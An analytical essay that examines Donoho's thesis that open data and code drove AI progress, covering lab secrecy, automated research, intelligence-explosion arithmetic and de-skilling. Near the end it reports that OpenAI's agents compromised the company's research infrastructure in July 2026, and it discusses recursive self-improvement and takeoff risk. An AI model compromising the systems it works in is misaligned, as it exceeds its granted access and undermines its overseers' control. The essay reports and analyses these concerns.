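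This is awkward for Donoho, who had singled out Meta, Facebook's parent company, as the exception among large companies. He praised its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, for defending openness before the US Senate, and credited the company with sharing PyTorch, a widely used programming tool, and the Llama models. Llama 3.1 was one of the leading open-weight models of 2024, but by December 2026 the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. Donoho had also called the move to frictionless reproducibility irreversible. The technology for sharing still exists, but many researchers and companies have stopped using it.

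If openness drives progress, this retreat from openness should slow it. The retreat is the closest thing to a natural test of Donoho's thesis, and so far the leading companies show no sign of slowing down. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are also improving faster.

But spending on computing rose enormously over the same years, and AI systems began to do some of the research. Either change could have hidden a slowdown caused by secrecy. Anthropic seems to think that sharing speeds up research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers".

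A defender of Donoho could also reply that the exchange has moved inside the companies. Colleagues at a large laboratory can presumably use the same data, rerun one another's code and compare scores on the same tests. Outsiders can't check this, but OpenAI has measured 13 models on one fixed dataset, which suggests that it follows at least some of these practices. This reply would preserve Donoho's mechanism but weaken his case for openness. He argued that progress was fast because sharing let so many people around the world contribute. If a few thousand employees can do as well in private, progress depends on low friction between colleagues and doesn't require public access.

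The defender could add that closed companies still draw on public research, including tools and model designs published years ago. Public competition also still produces useful methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Muon, a training method developed in that contest, has since been used to train much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Ideas can also spread through papers without code, though less reliably. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Raff, who tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5 percent.

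If companies depend on this public supply, secrecy would slow them only once they had used up what others had already published. The fall in code sharing across all five conferences began only in 2025, so it is too early to tell whether secrecy will slow them.

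## Automated research and the forecast of no intelligence explosion

Donoho expected computers to take over much of the routine work of improving models. He thought this would stop well short of the intelligence explosion that Good described, because he assumed people would keep supplying the ideas. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test that assumption.

### The reproducibility singularity

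Kurzweil dated the singularity by the shrinking time between notable events, and also by the moment when machines do more computing than living brains. Donoho sets aside the second method because nobody can observe that moment directly, whereas people can sense whether events are coming faster. He also mentions Michael Feldman's objection to the first method, that Kurzweil may have picked events that suited his conclusion.

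In Donoho's version, the reproducibility singularity, the human effort needed to reproduce a result falls to zero. He argues that the time a field needs to adopt a new leading method then also shrinks to almost nothing, as he saw with Seurat.

But reducing the effort of copying to zero doesn't reduce the time between discoveries to zero. If that time kept falling toward zero, discoveries would come faster without limit. Once the student in the leaf contest can copy the leading program without effort, copying can't get any easier, and the next improvement still comes only when somebody thinks of it.

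Donoho points out that a singularity in mathematics need not blow up. His example is the function sgn(x − s)·|x − s|^α, where sgn gives the sign of a number and α is zero or more. If α = 0, the function jumps from −1 before the point s to 1 after it, so it has a singularity at s but never gets large. He requires only that a singularity mark a noticeable break between before and after.

He is less clear about when the singularity occurs. In one passage he proposes that "we are at a singularity" already, but he later writes that a further development, "computation on research artifacts", will mark the actual moment. By the later account, the singularity was still ahead in 2023 and depends on automation as well as sharing.

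### Programs that rework earlier studies

Computation on research artifacts means writing programs that take the code and data of earlier studies, alter them and run the result as new research. Donoho and Matan Gavish described the idea in 2011 and 2012. Their software would automatically save everything behind each published number. A researcher could then have a program replace algorithm A with algorithm B throughout project X and rerun it. The new table of results would be project Y. Another program could recalculate a published number many times on resampled data, to show how much of it might be due to chance.

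CodaLab, a platform for running contests, could already do a small part of this in 2023. It could replace the public test data with a private set and score a contest entry again.

Donoho describes two operations that such programs can apply to any shared workflow:

- **Wrapping.** The program adds a step before the workflow to prepare its inputs, or a step after it to adjust its outputs.
- **Tweaking.** The program finds settings that the original researchers left alone, tries many combinations and keeps the best.

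The student with the leaves did both by hand when she added her lighting step and varied two settings. A program could do the same work on a much larger scale. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, more than any student would try by hand. Tools such as Google's Vizier already searched settings automatically when Donoho wrote.

Each new workflow comes with a score, so the program can start again from its own best result. Donoho notes that this begins to resemble Good's machine that designs better machines. He grants that it could produce a "hard takeoff" in model performance. The term, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, refers to machine intelligence suddenly expanding its own powers. Donoho suggests that the 2010s were a slower version of such a takeoff, with people still doing much of the work.

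But Donoho predicts that automated wrapping and tweaking by themselves will give only "incremental bumps to performance". He expects computers to quickly "mine out the value of each human-supplied idea" and then need another. A search over the settings of one kind of network can find the best network of that kind, but it won't produce a different kind.

Donoho expects people to choose the general design of a model and the kinds of settings worth exploring, and computers to find the best version within those limits. He takes this division of labor from the statistician Peter Huber, who distinguished strategy from tactics in data analysis.

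### How a shortage of ideas limits progress

A simple model shows how much depends on this division. Suppose researchers have ten useful ideas a year, and each makes training 8 percent more efficient. If they use all ten, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.08^10, or about 2.2, each year.

| Ideas used in a year | Gain from each | Yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 5, because testing is slow | 8% | 1.5 times |
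| 10, with instant testing | 8% | 2.2 times |
| 20, with instant testing | 8% | 4.7 times |
| 20, with instant testing | 4% | 2.2 times |

Faster testing helps until researchers have tried every idea they have. After that, even instant testing can't raise growth above 2.2 times a year. Doubling the supply of ideas raises growth to 4.7 times a year, which is two years of progress in one.

In the model, a takeoff can also be real but brief. Suppose slow testing has left a backlog of 30 good ideas. If testing suddenly became instant, researchers could use those 30 plus the year's ten new ones, and efficiency would rise about 22-fold. The next year, with the backlog used up, it would rise only 2.2-fold. To an outsider, the first year would look like the start of an intelligence explosion. This is one way to reconcile Donoho's "hard takeoff" with his "incremental bumps".

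A lasting intelligence explosion would require better models to supply more ideas, which would produce still better models. If the supply started at ten ideas a year and doubled annually, efficiency would grow 2.2-fold in the first year, 4.7-fold in the second and 22-fold in the third. But the easiest ideas may run out. In the last row of the table, AI doubles the number of ideas while the value of each one halves, and progress is no faster than before.

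So Donoho's forecast depends on who supplies the ideas, and on whether the supply grows faster than new ideas lose value.

### Where new ideas come from

At OpenAI, the division of labor in 2026 looked much like the one Donoho predicted. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. People set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

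That share is a crude measure, because a short plan can matter more than the thousands of lines of code that carry it out. The agents also needed help. According to the same report, people had intervened at least once over the previous six months in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The company updated its figures in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help:

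| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's comment that "humans are still central to AI development". A researcher had already thought of each task and handed it over, so even a success rate of 100 percent wouldn't show that agents can come up with the ideas.

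According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, they estimated that overall progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

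METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role, and METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was ambiguous.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI supplied ideas. In the model above, progress doubles when researchers go from ten ideas a year to twenty. It also doubles when they test all ten of their ideas instead of five, and Donoho expected computers to help with testing. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because faster testing stops adding speed once researchers have no untested ideas left.

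AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is clearer evidence that AI can supply ideas. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, but the system itself found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49.

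An automated research system can make progress despite poor judgment when tests take little compute. If it can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones, it can try a hundred and keep the three that raise the score. Donoho's practices make this possible, so they weaken his case for leaving strategy to people, at least where a small experiment is enough to evaluate an idea. When one test takes a large training run, choosing which ideas to test still requires good judgment.

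Donoho's forecast still holds if he meant only that wrapping and tweaking won't produce superintelligence by themselves. It no longer works as a general argument against an intelligence explosion, because people aren't the only source of ideas.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as ideas get harder to find. In September, he wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding in November weakens that observation but doesn't refute it, since a single doubling at one company isn't runaway acceleration. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

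People can also slow progress even if they supply none of the ideas. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If agents did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast.

### Cause, pace and danger

At the end of the preprint, Donoho explains his thesis to an imaginary five-year-old who has heard that AI may put everyone out of work or kill them. He answers that the superpower is a better way of doing research, that research will keep getting faster, and that "It's not dangerous." He conflates three claims, about what caused past progress, how fast future progress will be, and whether it threatens anyone.

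If Donoho is completely right that sharing data, code and scored tasks produced the progress of the 2010s, that would remove one reason for alarm, because people could no longer treat the sudden progress as a sign of a mysterious power inside the machines. But we couldn't predict from this what will happen once the machines are good enough to contribute to the research.

Frictionless reproducibility might even be a reason to expect faster progress, because the practices that let strangers build on one another's work may also let computers do the research themselves. The open data, runnable code and automatic scores that Donoho wanted are also what an AI agent needs to run unsupervised. AlphaEvolve, for example, can work only on problems whose solutions a program can score.

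A model can do harm without an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also writes that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.

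Fast progress doesn't prove that current models are dangerous, either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Donoho objected to predictions of doom mainly because the links they drew between AI progress and mass destruction were vague. It is fair to ask for evidence of those links, but a history of how machine learning sped up can't provide it or show that nobody could. Some of the people closest to the work are more worried than he is. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called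 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### The loss of older skills

Donoho does see one drawback in the new way of working. He thinks a "rapid de-skilling transition" may be starting, in which young researchers at first don't want to learn the mathematical analysis of models and later can't.

Donoho's evidence is a story from Apratim Dey, a doctoral student at Stanford. In the spring of 2023, a computer science class there read a statistics paper, about twenty years old, on what happens when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The teachers called the paper fundamental, but the students didn't like it. It analyzed a theoretical model, and they didn't know whether that model described any real data or how to improve it. They also complained that such research could take years to publish and that no one would read it. Donoho admits that they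 may have disliked only that paper.

The students' first complaint is a reasonable scientific question. Their other complaints are about careers, and Donoho's practices may do real damage to those, because those practices reward work that other people can rerun and improve within a week.

In *Data Science*, a 2025 reply, Emilio Porcu and his co-authors accept that there is a singularity in computational work but fear it will lead to a "schism" between computation and theory, especially if nobody measures which discoveries are useful. They propose rating discoveries to separate the useful ones from the redundant or merely incremental. A leaderboard can't do this because it counts any gain in the score, whether or not anyone learned something from it.

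De-skilling would also tighten the limit Donoho described on automated research. If people stop learning to analyze models, they will probably supply fewer new ideas, and research will depend more on ideas from AI. Someone will still have to check the ideas that can't be judged by a score.
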